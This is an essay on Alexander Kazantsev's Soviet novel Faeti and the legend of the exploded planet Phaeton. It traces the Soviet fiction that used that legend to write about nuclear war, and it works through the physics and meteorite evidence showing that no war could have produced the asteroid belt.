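# Kazantsev's Faeti: a Soviet novel about a planet destroyed by its own war

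## The missing planet and the Soviet stories that destroyed it

Alexander Kazantsev's Soviet science-fiction novel *Faeti* ran in the magazine *Iskatel'* from 1971 to 1973 and came out as a book in 1974. In the novel, the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter are the remains of Phaeton, an inhabited planet whose people destroyed it with atomic weapons. Some survivors reach Earth.

A German astronomer proposed the planet in 1802, long before Kazantsev wrote about it. By 1971 other Soviet writers had already published stories in which it was destroyed, though not always by bombs.

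### The gap at 2.8

The idea goes back to a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Daniel Titius noticed in the eighteenth century and Johann Elert Bode, another German astronomer, took up in 1772. The pattern starts with the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, doubling each time after the 3. Adding 4 to each number and dividing by 10 gives results close to the planets' distances in astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). As a formula this is *r* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with *n* = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, and one more for each step outward. Mercury fits only without the second term.

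| Body | *n* | Distance by the rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| (gap) | 3 | 2.8 | |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.19 |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.07 |

The Titius-Bode rule has no generally accepted derivation from physics, and its prediction for Neptune, discovered in 1846, is wrong by almost nine astronomical units. The rule looked much better in the 1780s, because William Herschel had discovered Uranus in 1781 very near the distance it gives for the next planet after Saturn. This unplanned confirmation drew attention to the one gap in the pattern, at 2.8 units. Bode urged astronomers to look for a planet there, and at a congress in 1796 a group of them divided up the sky for the search.

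Giuseppe Piazzi, who was not part of the group, found Ceres more or less by chance at Palermo on 1 January 1801. Its distance from the Sun turned out to be 2.77 astronomical units, and for a little over a year it seemed to be the missing planet. Then in March 1802 Heinrich Olbers, a physician and astronomer in Bremen, found a second body, Pallas, at almost the same distance. The rule predicted only one planet there, and both bodies were very small.

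Olbers proposed a solution in a letter to Herschel that May. He suggested that Ceres and Pallas might be pieces of a single larger planet that had burst millions of years ago, either because a comet hit it or because something inside it exploded. This disruption hypothesis preserved the rule, since one planet would once have filled the gap. Astronomers could also test it, because there should be more pieces to find. Karl Ludwig Harding found Juno in 1804, and Olbers found Vesta in 1807. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange supported the idea in 1814.

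The new discoveries were weaker evidence than they must have seemed, because any theory that puts many small bodies in that region would predict more of them. The orbits offered a sharper test. When a planet explodes, every fragment starts its new orbit from the same place, so at first all the orbits pass through that place. Early writers thought the orbits of the four known asteroids nearly intersected. Gehrels (1971), in *Physical Studies of Minor Planets*, had the orbit specialist Paul Herget calculate how close various pairs come, and the supposed intersections had no basis. This removes the one observation that had pointed specifically to a single explosion, but it doesn't refute Olbers, because Jupiter's pull slowly turns the orbits of asteroids and would have erased any common crossing point over millions of years.

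Johann Gottlieb Radlof, a linguist and retired teacher, named Olbers's planet Phaethon in an 1823 book on the shattering of two great planets. In the Greek myth, Phaethon is the son of the sun god Helios. He insists on driving his father's chariot for a day and loses control of it, and Zeus destroys him. Radlof linked the planet to this legend, which he thought preserved the memory of a real event in the sky. Olbers had not relied on myth, but people began early on to read myths as distorted eyewitness reports of the planet's fate, and they never entirely stopped.

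### Phaeton among Soviet astronomers

Several Soviet scientists still defended some version of the hypothesis after the Second World War, though most astronomers now think that Jupiter's gravity kept the material from ever gathering into a planet. One of these scientists, Vasily Fesenkov, proposed a model in 1950 and later rejected it. Two proposals from the 1950s show what a respectable account of the planet's death looked like when Soviet novelists took up the subject.

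Ivan Putilin suggested in 1953 that Phaeton spun itself to pieces. Putilin's planet was slightly larger than Mars, about 6,880 kilometres across, and turned once every 2.6 hours, so a point on its equator moved at about 2.3 kilometres a second. The planet bulged more and more until material near the equator flew off. Gases from the interior then escaped in a series of explosions, which threw out more debris and produced the asteroid families, groups of asteroids on similar orbits.

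The figure of 2.6 hours is plausible. A rigid ball with the density of Mars would start to lose material from its equator only if its day were shorter than about 1.7 hours. But a real planet flattens as it spins, and a uniform fluid body of that density cannot settle into a balanced ellipsoid if its day is shorter than about 2.9 hours. Putilin's planet would therefore have been unstable. It is harder to explain how it could have come to spin that fast. Mars takes more than 24 hours to turn, and Jupiter, the fastest-spinning planet, takes nearly ten. Few of Putilin's colleagues accepted the idea.

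Two years later Konstantin Savchenko, an astronomer in Odesa, proposed that a collision had destroyed Phaeton. In his account, Ceres, Pallas, Juno and Vesta were Phaeton's moons, not fragments of it. A fifth moon, about as big as Ceres, circled near the edge of the planet's Hill sphere, the region inside which a planet's gravity can hold a satellite against the pull of the Sun. Jupiter's gravity gradually pulled this moon loose. It then orbited the Sun for millions of years, repeatedly passing close to Phaeton and picking up speed, until it struck the planet. Phaeton shattered, and its four remaining moons went into orbit around the Sun.

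To do this, a body the size of Ceres would have had to hit at nearly 20 kilometres a second. At 2.8 astronomical units from the Sun, Phaeton would have moved at only about 18 kilometres a second, and two bodies orbiting in the same direction on similar paths collide at much lower speeds than that. The close passes would have had to put the lost moon on a steeply tilted or very elongated orbit before the collision.

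In one theory the planet's own rotation destroys it, and in the other an escaped moon does. Neither theory requires inhabitants, so a novelist who wanted a civilisation on Phaeton had to supply both the people and a reason for them to matter.

### A war on somebody else's planet

In *Nuclear-War Themes in Soviet Science Fiction* (1989), the Russian critic Vladimir Gakov and Paul Brians, an American scholar of nuclear-war fiction, describe an unspoken Soviet taboo on showing a future nuclear war on Earth. Writers who wanted to write about nuclear war anyway moved it to another planet or into the distant past.

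No decree set out this unspoken rule, so we have to infer the reasons for it. One plausible reason is that official doctrine promised humanity a communist future, and a story in which everybody dies first contradicts that promise. The genre's position in Soviet publishing probably also mattered. The literary scholar Matthias Schwartz points out in *Guests from Outer Space* that after the First Soviet Writers' Congress of 1934, science fiction came under children's and popular-science literature, where the ideological pressure was lighter than in "serious" writing for adults.

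Soviet science fiction writers had only limited freedom. *Science Fiction* (1974), an article in the American magazine *Reason*, describes the typical books of the 1930s as stories about developing Siberia or about Soviet military power, with many plots about foreign spies trying to sabotage the Five-Year Plan. Yuri Dolgushin wrote *The Generator of Miracles*, about thought transmission and immortality, in 1939, but it was not published as a book until 1959. Because officials grouped the genre with popular science, writers still had some room if they stayed close to what scientists were discussing, which included Phaeton.

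The change came with the Thaw, the loosening of cultural controls in the late 1950s and early 1960s. *Kazantsev and Efremov*, a Swarthmore College teaching page, treats Ivan Efremov's *The Andromeda Nebula* (1957) as the turning point. The page describes Kazantsev as one of the writers left behind by the new fiction, who still used the obligatory clichés of Socialist Realism, the official literary doctrine.

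In Efremov's novel, a starship from a peaceful, communist Earth visits the planet Zirda, which has stopped answering messages, and the crew find it overgrown with black poppies. Its people had carried out careless nuclear experiments and relied on dangerous forms of atomic energy, and radiation built up until it killed them. There is no war, and the planet is still intact. Efremov worked out a plot in which humanity has come through safely and learns what it escaped by finding a civilization that killed itself.

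In Vasily Popov's *The Voice of the Lost Planet* (*Golos pogibshey planety*), the disguise is so thin that Popov jokes about it. A drop-shaped lump of metal falls into a lake and turns out to be a spacecraft carrying a recording and two bodies, apparently an adult and a child. The dead pilot's story is about a planet in the constellation Eridanus that once had more than ten states and now has two, the Violet republic under a president and the Blue republic under a chairman. Violet bombers with atomic weapons circle their bases day and night, and a new group takes off every four hours. This is called "continuous combat readiness". The base commander, who praises the arrangement as a work of genius, is also one of the heads of a company that sells underground shelters.

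Popov's narrator blames the translation for making everything so familiar. A conceited computer decoded the recording, and since it has no imagination, it changed whatever struck it as odd into something human. It made triangular windows rectangular, because triangular windows are inconvenient, and gave characters called Va and Do ordinary Earth names. The narrator has put back what he could and apologises for the rest. This reads very much like a sly reference to the rule that moved the story to Eridanus.

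Phaeton suited the purpose better than Eridanus did. It was another planet and it was in the distant past, so it met both conditions. Unlike an invented planet around another star, it was also in our solar system, so a reader could look up the asteroids in an astronomy book and find photographs and orbits of what the novelist said were its ruins.

Vladimir Obruchev's story, published posthumously in 1961, is the most direct. Someone drops a bomb into a volcano on Phaeton, starting a chain reaction that destroys the planet. The SF Encyclopedia describes Obruchev as an academician who wrote "geographical fantasies" in the manner of Jules Verne, and the volcano is a geologist's touch. It also helps explain how a bomb could destroy a planet, since the bomb only has to start the reaction and the planet supplies the explosive material.

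Two more Phaeton stories came out in 1960, Lev Mitrofanov's *On the Tenth Planet* and Georgy Martynov's *The Heritage of the Phaetonians*. Martynov's story is the best evidence that the planet was more than a symbol of nuclear war, because no such war takes place in it.

Martynov begins with Soviet cosmonauts on Venus, who find a metal ring two hundred metres across with a forest growing through it. It is a spaceship from Phaeton, the fifth planet, and its trail leads to a sealed vault in Antarctica. There a recorded image of a Phaetonian named Iaia tells twelve scientists how Phaeton ended. The planet was doomed long before anyone lived there. It drifted slightly outward, towards Jupiter, with every orbit of the Sun, and at some future approach Jupiter's gravity would pull it apart. Phaetonian astronomers worked out the date, which was far enough ahead that no one then alive was in danger.

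The Phaetonians planned either to push their planet back towards the Sun or to leave it. They could not find a way to move the planet. To prepare for leaving, they chose to have fewer children, and by the time their explorers had found an empty world 48 light years away, the population had fallen to a fifth of its former size. The evacuation took seventy Phaetonian years, at least two hundred of ours. The listening scientists guess that there were half a billion passengers, a thousand to a ship, which makes five hundred thousand ships, or six or seven departures a day for two centuries. Seven ships were lost. Eight scientists stayed behind to film the end and finish the vault on Earth, and from Earth they watched Jupiter tear Phaeton apart. A fragment then landed beside their ship and destroyed the fuel they needed to follow the others.

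The planet breaks up for natural reasons, as it does in Putilin and Savchenko, and Martynov uses its inhabitants to show what a united society can do about it. He openly compares the Phaetonians' concern for their great-grandchildren with that of the people who first set out to build communism, and the listeners ask themselves whether humanity, facing the same fate, would have managed to act together. That question is somewhat pointed in a book from 1960, but Martynov raises it by showing a species that succeeded, whereas Obruchev and later Kazantsev show one that wrecked its planet.

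American writers had written about the same planet earlier. Pulp magazine stories of the 1920s and 1930s often called it Bodia, after Bode, and usually gave it a human population, sometimes an advanced one from which the people of Earth descended. The stories lacked a convincing way to destroy a planet, which the atomic bomb seemed to provide after 1945. In Robert Heinlein's *Space Cadet* (1948), explorers in the asteroid belt find evidence that the inhabitants of the fifth planet blew it up, and several works of the 1950s used the idea as a warning about nuclear weapons.

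This need not mean that Soviet writers borrowed it. Writers in both countries could read about Olbers's hypothesis in astronomy books and, after 1949, about both countries' bombs in the newspapers. Americans who wanted to write about nuclear war could set it in Florida, as Pat Frank did in *Alas, Babylon* (1959), and they used the lost planet because it made a good story. Soviet authors had few other places where they could set such a war.

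The idea of Phaeton was still current when Kazantsev, who had already used the planet in a 1961 film script, returned to it for *Faeti*. F. Yu. Zigel's popular book on the asteroids, published in 1969 by the Moscow scientific publisher Nauka, has a chapter called "Was there ever a planet Phaeton?", according to the contents list in Mir Titles' *The Minor Planets by F. Yu. Zigel’* (2025). In 1972, when the serial was halfway through its run, the Soyuzmultfilm studio released *Phaeton: The Son of the Sun*, a cartoon in which the asteroids are again the remains of a planet. Much of the cartoon also concerns the ancient-visitor hypothesis, the claim that beings from other worlds came to Earth in prehistory and influenced early humans. Kazantsev believed this claim and built the novel around it.

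## How Kazantsev's planet destroys itself

Kazantsev was an engineer who became a full-time writer after the Second World War. In 1946 he published a story that explained the Tunguska explosion as an alien spaceship blowing up. The explosion, on 30 June 1908, flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of remote Siberian forest. Expeditions that began in 1927 found no crater and no large piece of a meteorite. By 1946, readers knew of a weapon that could do this sort of damage. The Hiroshima bomb had exploded about 600 metres above the city in August 1945 and wrecked it without digging a crater.

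Kazantsev wrote fiction about a spaceship exploding over Tunguska, and he believed it had happened. Nobody has found wreckage of a ship there, and an asteroid or piece of comet bursting in the air would also explain the flattened forest. A small asteroid burst this way above Chelyabinsk in 2013, and many dashboard cameras recorded it.

Kazantsev could use the asteroids in a similar way on a larger scale, since nobody saw what produced them and a novelist can make the cause a nuclear explosion. He did this in *A Visitor from Outer Space*, an unproduced 1961 film script in which a nuclear war destroys Phaeton. The central idea of *Faeti* was therefore at least ten years old when the serial began.

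### One catastrophe, three parts

*Faeti* is a trilogy. Goodreads lists the parts of the 1974 hardcover as "The Destruction of Faena", "Sons of the Sun" and "Brothers". Faena is the novel's name for Phaeton. Judging by the titles, the planet is destroyed in the first part, and the other two deal with what came after.

English readers have probably only had the first part of the trilogy. The 1989 Raduga paperback uses that part's title, *The Destruction of Faena*, and Author Wars' *The Destruction of Faena* lists it at 278 pages. The publisher could have given the whole trilogy that title, but the Russian text runs to 464 pages and would have been hard to fit into 278 without cuts. A 256-page Sinhala translation also seems to contain only the first part, since Goodreads lists it as the first book of the series and dates the original to 1971.

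After their atomic war, the Faetians, as Kazantsev calls the planet's people, escape to Earth and pass on part of their culture to the prehistoric people there. According to the blurb for the 1974 edition, the novel also deals with the origin of life on Earth. Phobos and Deimos, the moons of Mars, appear in the blurb as well, so Mars evidently has some part in the story.

Anyone who outlived Faena must have been off the planet when it broke up, so the Faetians must have had spaceflight before then. That a spacefaring people destroyed its planet in a war goes against a hopeful idea in Soviet science fiction. In *The Heart of the Serpent* (1958), Efremov had argued that any beings able to travel between stars must already have outgrown war. The Faetians only have to travel between planets, so they don't strictly refute him, but their technical progress has clearly not made them peaceful.

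### Romeo and Juliet with atomic weapons

Kazantsev adapted *Romeo and Juliet* for the story of Faena. The obvious reason to use the play is that its lovers are on opposite sides of a conflict, which gives the reader someone to care about on each. The way Shakespeare's disaster comes about also suits a story about nuclear war.

The Montagues and Capulets keep up an old feud whose cause nobody in the play explains. Tybalt chooses to pick a fight, and Romeo chooses to kill him after Mercutio's death. Romeo is banished, and Friar Laurence then plans for Juliet to fake her death. The plan fails by accident. Officials who suspect plague in a house shut the messenger inside before he can take the explanation to Romeo, and Romeo, who thinks Juliet is dead, poisons himself shortly before she wakes.

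The feud is more to blame for all this than the undelivered letter. The lovers needed a secret letter only because their families were enemies, and in a friendlier city the same delay would have done no harm. Either family could have stopped this chain of events by ending the feud at any time over many years, but by the last act only good luck could stop it.

Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness. In October 1960, American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising Moon and reported a missile attack. Officers doubted the report, and the United States did not retaliate. Such an error is dangerous only if two countries already have missiles aimed at each other, and they can change that much more easily in a quiet year than in the minutes after an alarm.

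The ending of *Romeo and Juliet* is harder to adapt to this story. The two fathers make peace over their children's bodies, so the deaths at least end the feud. If a war destroys the whole planet, nobody is left there to make peace, and any reconciliation has to take place among survivors elsewhere or among the novel's readers.

### The warning

The novel's warning doesn't depend on whether Phaeton existed. People usually learn from a war because some of them live through it. After 1945, the survivors could describe what had happened and try to prevent it from happening again. A war that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it, so a society that wants to avoid one has to work out the danger beforehand, from smaller disasters or from imagined ones like the war in *Faeti*.

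In May 1972, while *Iskatel'* was serializing the novel, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites and left most cities on both sides open to attack. The treaty's defenders thought this made war less likely, since neither government could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. That reasoning is sound as long as both governments keep calm and their warning systems work. Kazantsev's story, in which an inherited feud ends in disaster, is a reason to doubt that those conditions will always hold.

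Breaking up the planet adds little to the warning. Efremov's planet Zirda stays intact, and its people still die. The asteroids make Kazantsev's version more vivid, but they also tie it to a claim about physics that could turn out to be false. The survivors also weaken the warning, because readers may conclude that a few clever people will always escape in time.

Gakov and Brians have a low opinion of the book, which they call a "von Däniken-type story". Erich von Däniken is the Swiss author of *Chariots of the Gods?* (1968), which treats ancient myths and monuments as records of alien visits. The label describes the type of story fairly, although Kazantsev was writing about alien visitors more than twenty years before von Däniken's book appeared. It also has some force as a criticism, because a novel about nuclear war ought to keep the reader's attention on why the war started, and a trilogy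 that continues for two more parts after the planet's end could easily draw attention away from that.

Readers on Goodreads are kinder. The trilogy has only 77 ratings there, but nearly half give it five stars. One reviewer calls it naive, romantic and in places stupid, and recommends it for children under ten, but admires the portrait of Galaktion, a respected Soviet scientist who can see nothing except Marxism and the Western threat. If Kazantsev meant this portrait as satire, he used a Soviet novel to mock the suspicion that keeps an arms race going. Another reviewer complains of gaps in the plot and unscientific facts but thinks the book will please people who like ancient aliens.

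### What Kazantsev believed

Kazantsev collected events and legends that he took as evidence for the ancient-visitor hypothesis. In *Faeti* he gave the visitors a home planet and a reason to leave it. The title "Sons of the Sun" fits his interest in ancient visitors, since both Egyptian pharaohs and Inca rulers claimed descent from a sun god. But such claims are poor evidence of visitors, because the Sun is the most conspicuous thing in the sky and crops depend on it. Kings in Egypt and Peru could easily have claimed it as an ancestor without any contact with Faena.

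His belief in visitors also doesn't commit him to everything in the novel. Beings from another star could have come to Earth even if there was never a planet between Mars and Jupiter, and such a planet could have broken up without ever being inhabited. To treat *Faeti* as possible history, a reader has to accept that the planet existed, that people lived on it, that their war destroyed it and that some of them reached Earth. Evidence for any one of these claims wouldn't establish the rest.

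The last step also limits when the planet could have broken up. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and our species is about 300,000 years old. If refugees from Faena taught prehistoric people, the planet must have broken up within the last few million years, which is recent by astronomical standards.

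## Could a war have made the asteroid belt?

To turn a planet into asteroids, a war would have to break the rock and throw the pieces apart fast enough that gravity couldn't pull them back together. For a body as large as a planet, nearly all the energy would go into overcoming gravity. If bombs had only cracked Faena into boulders, the boulders would have settled back into a ball.

### How much energy it takes

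The least energy that will scatter a planet for good is its gravitational binding energy. To calculate it, imagine peeling the planet from the outside and carrying each thin layer far away. When the ball that remains has mass *m* and radius *r*, removing a layer of mass d*m* takes an energy of *Gm* d*m*/*r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. For a planet of uniform density, with mass *M* and radius *R*, the layers add up to

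*U* = 3*GM*²/5*R*

Putilin's Phaeton was slightly larger than Mars, so Mars is a reasonable stand-in for Faena. Its mass of 6.42 × 10²³ kilograms and radius of 3.39 × 10⁶ metres give a binding energy of about 4.9 × 10³⁰ joules. That equals about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ megatons of TNT, or the energy the Sun gives off in three and a half hours.

The total explosive power of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons, according to figures that the US Department of Energy declassified in the 1990s. Even if the Soviet Union had had as much again, breaking up the planet would have taken about 28 billion times the energy of both arsenals combined. If all the energy in those arsenals went into lifting rock off the surface of Mars, it would remove about five cubic kilometres.

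This estimate already understates the explosive energy needed, because real planets are denser towards the centre, which binds them more tightly, and real explosions lose most of their energy as heat and into the sky. A smaller planet would be easier to destroy, since at a given density the binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius. But everything now in the asteroid belt would form a ball only about 1,200 kilometres across, far too small to keep an atmosphere, and scattering even that would take more than two million times the energy of the two arsenals.

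Blowing Mars apart would take about 7.6 million joules per kilogram of its mass, while TNT releases about 4.2 million joules per kilogram. Even a planet with the mass and size of Mars made entirely of TNT would not release enough energy to blow itself apart.

### The sea as an explosive

The size of the arsenals matters much less if a bomb only has to start the reaction and the planet supplies the fuel, as in Vladimir Obruchev's earlier story about Phaeton. On a planet with life, the most plentiful nuclear fuel within reach of a bomb is probably the deuterium in the sea. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, makes up about 156 of every million hydrogen atoms in Earth's seawater.

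Earth's ocean has a mass of about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms and contains about 1.5 × 10⁴³ deuterium nuclei. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce either tritium or helium-3, each of which can fuse with another deuterium nucleus. If all the fuel burns, every six deuterium nuclei become two ordinary helium nuclei, two protons and two neutrons, and release 43.2 million electronvolts. That is 7.2 million electronvolts, or 1.15 × 10⁻¹² joules, per deuterium nucleus. Fusing all the ocean's deuterium would release about 1.7 × 10³¹ joules.

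Mars has 28 per cent of the Earth's surface area. An ocean of the same average depth there would yield about 4.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which is almost exactly the planet's binding energy.

| Quantity | Joules | Megatons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Binding energy of a planet like Mars | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All the deuterium in the Earth's ocean | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| The same for an equally deep ocean on Mars | 4.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
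| Binding energy of the whole belt as one body | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Twice the American stockpile of 1960 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 × 10⁴ |

The close match is a coincidence. A deeper sea would hold more fuel, and if the reaction stopped after the first step, with the tritium and helium-3 unburnt, the yield would fall to about a quarter. The match also requires all the energy to go into moving rock, but an explosion at the surface would mostly throw steam into space. Still, a cubic metre of ordinary seawater contains nearly three kilotons' worth of fuel, so it was reasonable to ask whether a bomb could set it off.

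### Why the sea doesn't burn

A fire spreads only if each newly heated part produces heat faster than it loses heat. The same is true of nuclear reactions, and physicists worked out this balance for air before they did for water.

Edward Teller raised the possibility of a burning atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Four years later, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a classified Los Alamos report on it. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the report's argument. The reaction they feared most was the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, which can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Some of that energy passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses and still found that the energy losses exceeded the gains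 at every temperature.

Teller's group found that the margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose, and they called for more work because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

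Bethe (1946), who had led the theory division at Los Alamos, explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why the Sun, which is mostly hydrogen, keeps burning while water heated by a bomb would not. The Sun is so large and opaque that radiation takes a very long time to escape, so its centre stays hot even though its reactions are extremely slow. A bomb under water heats only a small volume, which radiates its energy into the surrounding cold water almost at once. Bethe calculated that under those conditions even pure deuterium at 20 million degrees would fall far short of sustaining a chain reaction, and a bomb of that time heated the water around it to only about a million degrees.

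Bethe was writing before the hydrogen bomb, so his calculation had to be repeated for larger weapons. Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, did this in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975), after a magazine article had revived the fear. His laboratory modelled the release of 500 megatons, ten times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, in a sea with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium. The burning stopped after adding 0.006 per cent to the energy of the source.

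That is about 30 kilotons, and the real sea would produce far less. Two deuterium nuclei have to meet to fuse, so the rate depends on the square of their concentration. Batzel estimated that this reduces the energy by a factor of about 20,000, so fusion in the sea would add the equivalent of a tonne and a half of TNT to a 500-megaton explosion. The reaction also fell far short of spreading when his laboratory replaced the model sea with pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium.

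Calculations for particular bombs leave open whether a bigger one might work. Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, therefore looked for the conditions that any self-spreading nuclear detonation must meet, whatever starts it. They considered hot gas at a temperature similar to that of its radiation and gas much hotter than its radiation, and they allowed for fusion chain reactions. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans can sustain such a detonation under any circumstances.

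Their result is about the Earth, and Kazantsev could have given Faena a different sea. But it would have needed vastly more heavy water than ours, and heavy water poisons animals once it replaces enough of the ordinary water in their bodies. With a sea like ours, the Faetians could not have ignited the fuel in it, although there would have been enough to destroy their planet.

### What the belt is made of

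Even if the Faetians had a weapon based on physics we don't know, the asteroids should still look like pieces of one planet that broke up in the last few million years, as the story requires.

The asteroid belt's total mass is about 3 per cent of the Moon's and 0.4 per cent of that of Mars, so if the belt were the remains of a planet as massive as Mars, more than 99 per cent of that planet would be missing. Julio Fernández estimated in 2025 that the part of the belt where collisions still grind asteroids down loses about 0.009 per cent of its mass every million years. At that rate, ordinary losses from collisions over the last few million years are much too small to account for a missing planet.

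An explosion could have thrown the rest out of the solar system, but that would take far more energy than the planet's binding energy. Öpik (1978), in *The Missing Planet*, calculated that a fragment thrown against the planet's motion around the Sun needs more than 42 kilometres a second to escape. Each kilogram leaving at that speed carries over a hundred times the energy needed to free it from a planet like Mars. Fragments thrown forwards would need much less, and sunlight would carry off fine dust with no extra energy from the explosion, so the total energy needed would lie somewhere in between.

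The meteorites, most of which come from the belt, are stronger evidence because laboratories can analyze them directly. Rocks from one well-mixed planet have closely related proportions of the three stable isotopes of oxygen, as rocks from the Earth and the Moon do. Meteorites fall into many separate groups, and from these and other chemical differences researchers infer about a hundred parent bodies, perhaps more. A single badly mixed planet could account for a few of the groups, but it is hard to see how it could account for all of them.

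Many of these rocks have also never been inside a planet. A body the size of Mars gets hot enough to melt, and its iron sinks to form a core. In the most common meteorites, the chondrites, flakes of metal are still scattered among grains of stone. Some of their grains are about 4.57 billion years old, as old as the solar system, and the least altered chondrites contain dust from stars that died before the Sun formed. Strong heating would have destroyed this dust. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back 121 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023, and researchers reported in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025 that the sample contains the same kind of dust. Bennu orbits near the Earth, but it is a loose pile of rubble from a larger asteroid that broke up in the belt.

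Old minerals alone wouldn't rule out a recent explosion, because the rocks could have formed long before the planet exploded. However, cosmic rays penetrate only a metre or so into rock and slowly change the atoms there, so researchers can measure how long a meteorite has been a small object in open space. Many stony meteorites have been exposed for only some millions of years, which would fit Kazantsev's story. But some iron meteorites have been exposed for more than 500 million years, so they were already small objects long before there were people on Earth for the Faetians to teach.

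Astronomers explain the belt without a destroyed planet. Jupiter formed early, and its gravity stirred the small bodies nearby until they hit each other too fast to stick together. It also pushed many of them out of the region. Astronomers still disagree about how much material the belt had at the start. It may have held about as much as a planet and lost nearly all of it, or it may have been almost empty from the beginning.

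### Van Flandern's exploding planets

The American astronomer Tom Van Flandern defended the opposite view for some thirty years. Van Flandern (2007), in *The challenge of the exploded planet hypothesis*, listed eleven successful predictions and suggested that as many as six planets had exploded since the solar system formed. All the explosions he proposed had natural causes, so even if he was right, the existence of the Faetians would still require separate evidence.

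Van Flandern's best prediction, made at two astronomical meetings in 1991, was that spacecraft would find small moons around asteroids. He reasoned that a large fragment of an exploded planet would keep some of the debris in orbit around it. Most astronomers thought this very unlikely, and one publicly bet against it. In 1993 the Galileo spacecraft photographed a moon about a kilometre wide orbiting the asteroid Ida. *The Exploded Planet Hypothesis* (Van Flandern 2015), a blog's reprint of a text from 2000, treats this as a clear win over his critics. He was right about the moons, but later simulations showed that collisions between asteroids can also leave fragments orbiting one another. Sunlight can also spin a small asteroid up until it sheds enough material to form a moon, so finding a moon doesn't show whether a planet exploded.

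The shapes of the orbits do provide a test, which Simon Newcomb suggested in the 1860s. If the asteroids are fragments of one planet, their orbits should still pass through the distance from the Sun at which it broke up, which Van Flandern put at 2.82 astronomical units. An asteroid with average distance *a* and eccentricity *e* (zero for a circle, more for a longer ellipse) moves between *a*(1 − *e*) and *a*(1 + *e*) from the Sun. The further its average distance is from 2.82, the more elongated its orbit has to be to reach 2.82, so a graph of eccentricity against average distance should be empty below a V with its point at 2.82. Van Flandern plotted thousands of asteroids and found that the densest parts of the graph ran parallel to the V.

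The orbit of Vesta, the second most massive body in the belt, is not eccentric enough. Its average distance is 2.36 units, so it would need an eccentricity of at least 0.19. Its long-term average eccentricity is about 0.1, which takes it no further out than about 2.6 units. Van Flandern thought that collisions and Jupiter's pull had made many orbits rounder since the explosion, which could be true for small asteroids. But Vesta is over 500 kilometres wide, and a collision that changed its orbit this much would probably have shattered it. He also proposed that a second planet, near the orbit of Mars, had exploded. This might account for Vesta, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

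He used comets to date the last explosion. If comets are debris from an exploded planet, those now returning for the first time must all have been travelling for the same length of time. Comets on their first visit have similar orbital energies, corresponding to a period of 3.2 million years, and the similarity is closest among those with the best-measured orbits. This is better evidence than the moons, but the usual theory, in which comets come from a distant swarm around the Sun called the Oort cloud, also predicts similar energies. A period of 3.2 million years means an average distance of about 22,000 astronomical units. If a comet orbits much closer to the Sun than that, the galaxy's pull changes its orbit too slowly to bring it past Jupiter and Saturn in a single orbit, so most first-time visitors come from about that distance or beyond.

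An explosion would also probably destroy any comets it launched. Öpik estimated the pressure in the blast at 18 million atmospheres or more, at least ten million times what a comet's nucleus can stand. He was replying to Van Flandern's early version, in which the planet had 90 times the mass of the Earth. He added that its debris would have boiled off a layer of water 21 metres deep all round the Earth. Van Flandern later made the last planet smaller than the Moon, which avoids the boiling. A planet like Mars, with less than an eight-hundredth of the original mass, mostly avoids it too.

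Van Flandern also offered an explanation for why the belt has so much less mass than a planet. He argued that rock from more than about 40 kilometres down would vaporise once the pressure on it was gone, so only a planet's outer layers would survive as asteroids. But hot rock rises and loses pressure under the Earth's mid-ocean ridges all the time, and it partly melts there instead of vaporising.

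He took chondrules, the melted droplets in chondrites, as signs of the explosion. He also counted the salt found in a meteorite in the 1990s, which he thought came from a planet's ocean. Recent work offers a more ordinary origin for both. Sin-iti Sirono and Diego Turrini calculated in 2025 that chondrules would form when small, water-bearing bodies collided as Jupiter was growing, because the water flashed into steam and broke the molten rock into drops. In January 2025 researchers reported in *Nature* that the Bennu sample contains a series of salts from evaporated brine. The brine came from ice that melted inside Bennu's parent asteroid, so salt in a meteorite need not come from a planet's ocean.

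Van Flandern never convincingly explained why a planet would explode. In his 1978 paper, *A former asteroidal planet as the origin of comets*, he admitted that no suitable theory existed and asked readers to judge the evidence for the event on its own merits. That is a fair request, since people knew that the Sun shone long before they knew why. He later suggested that the cause might have been a sudden change of state in the planet's core, a natural nuclear reactor, or heat from hypothetical particles that carry gravity.

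Natural reactors ran in uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon about 1.8 billion years ago, but at low power, over hundreds of thousands of years. Geochemists estimate that Mars contains about 16 parts of uranium per billion. If every atom of it split at once, it would release about a sixth of the energy needed to overcome the planet's gravity and blow it apart.

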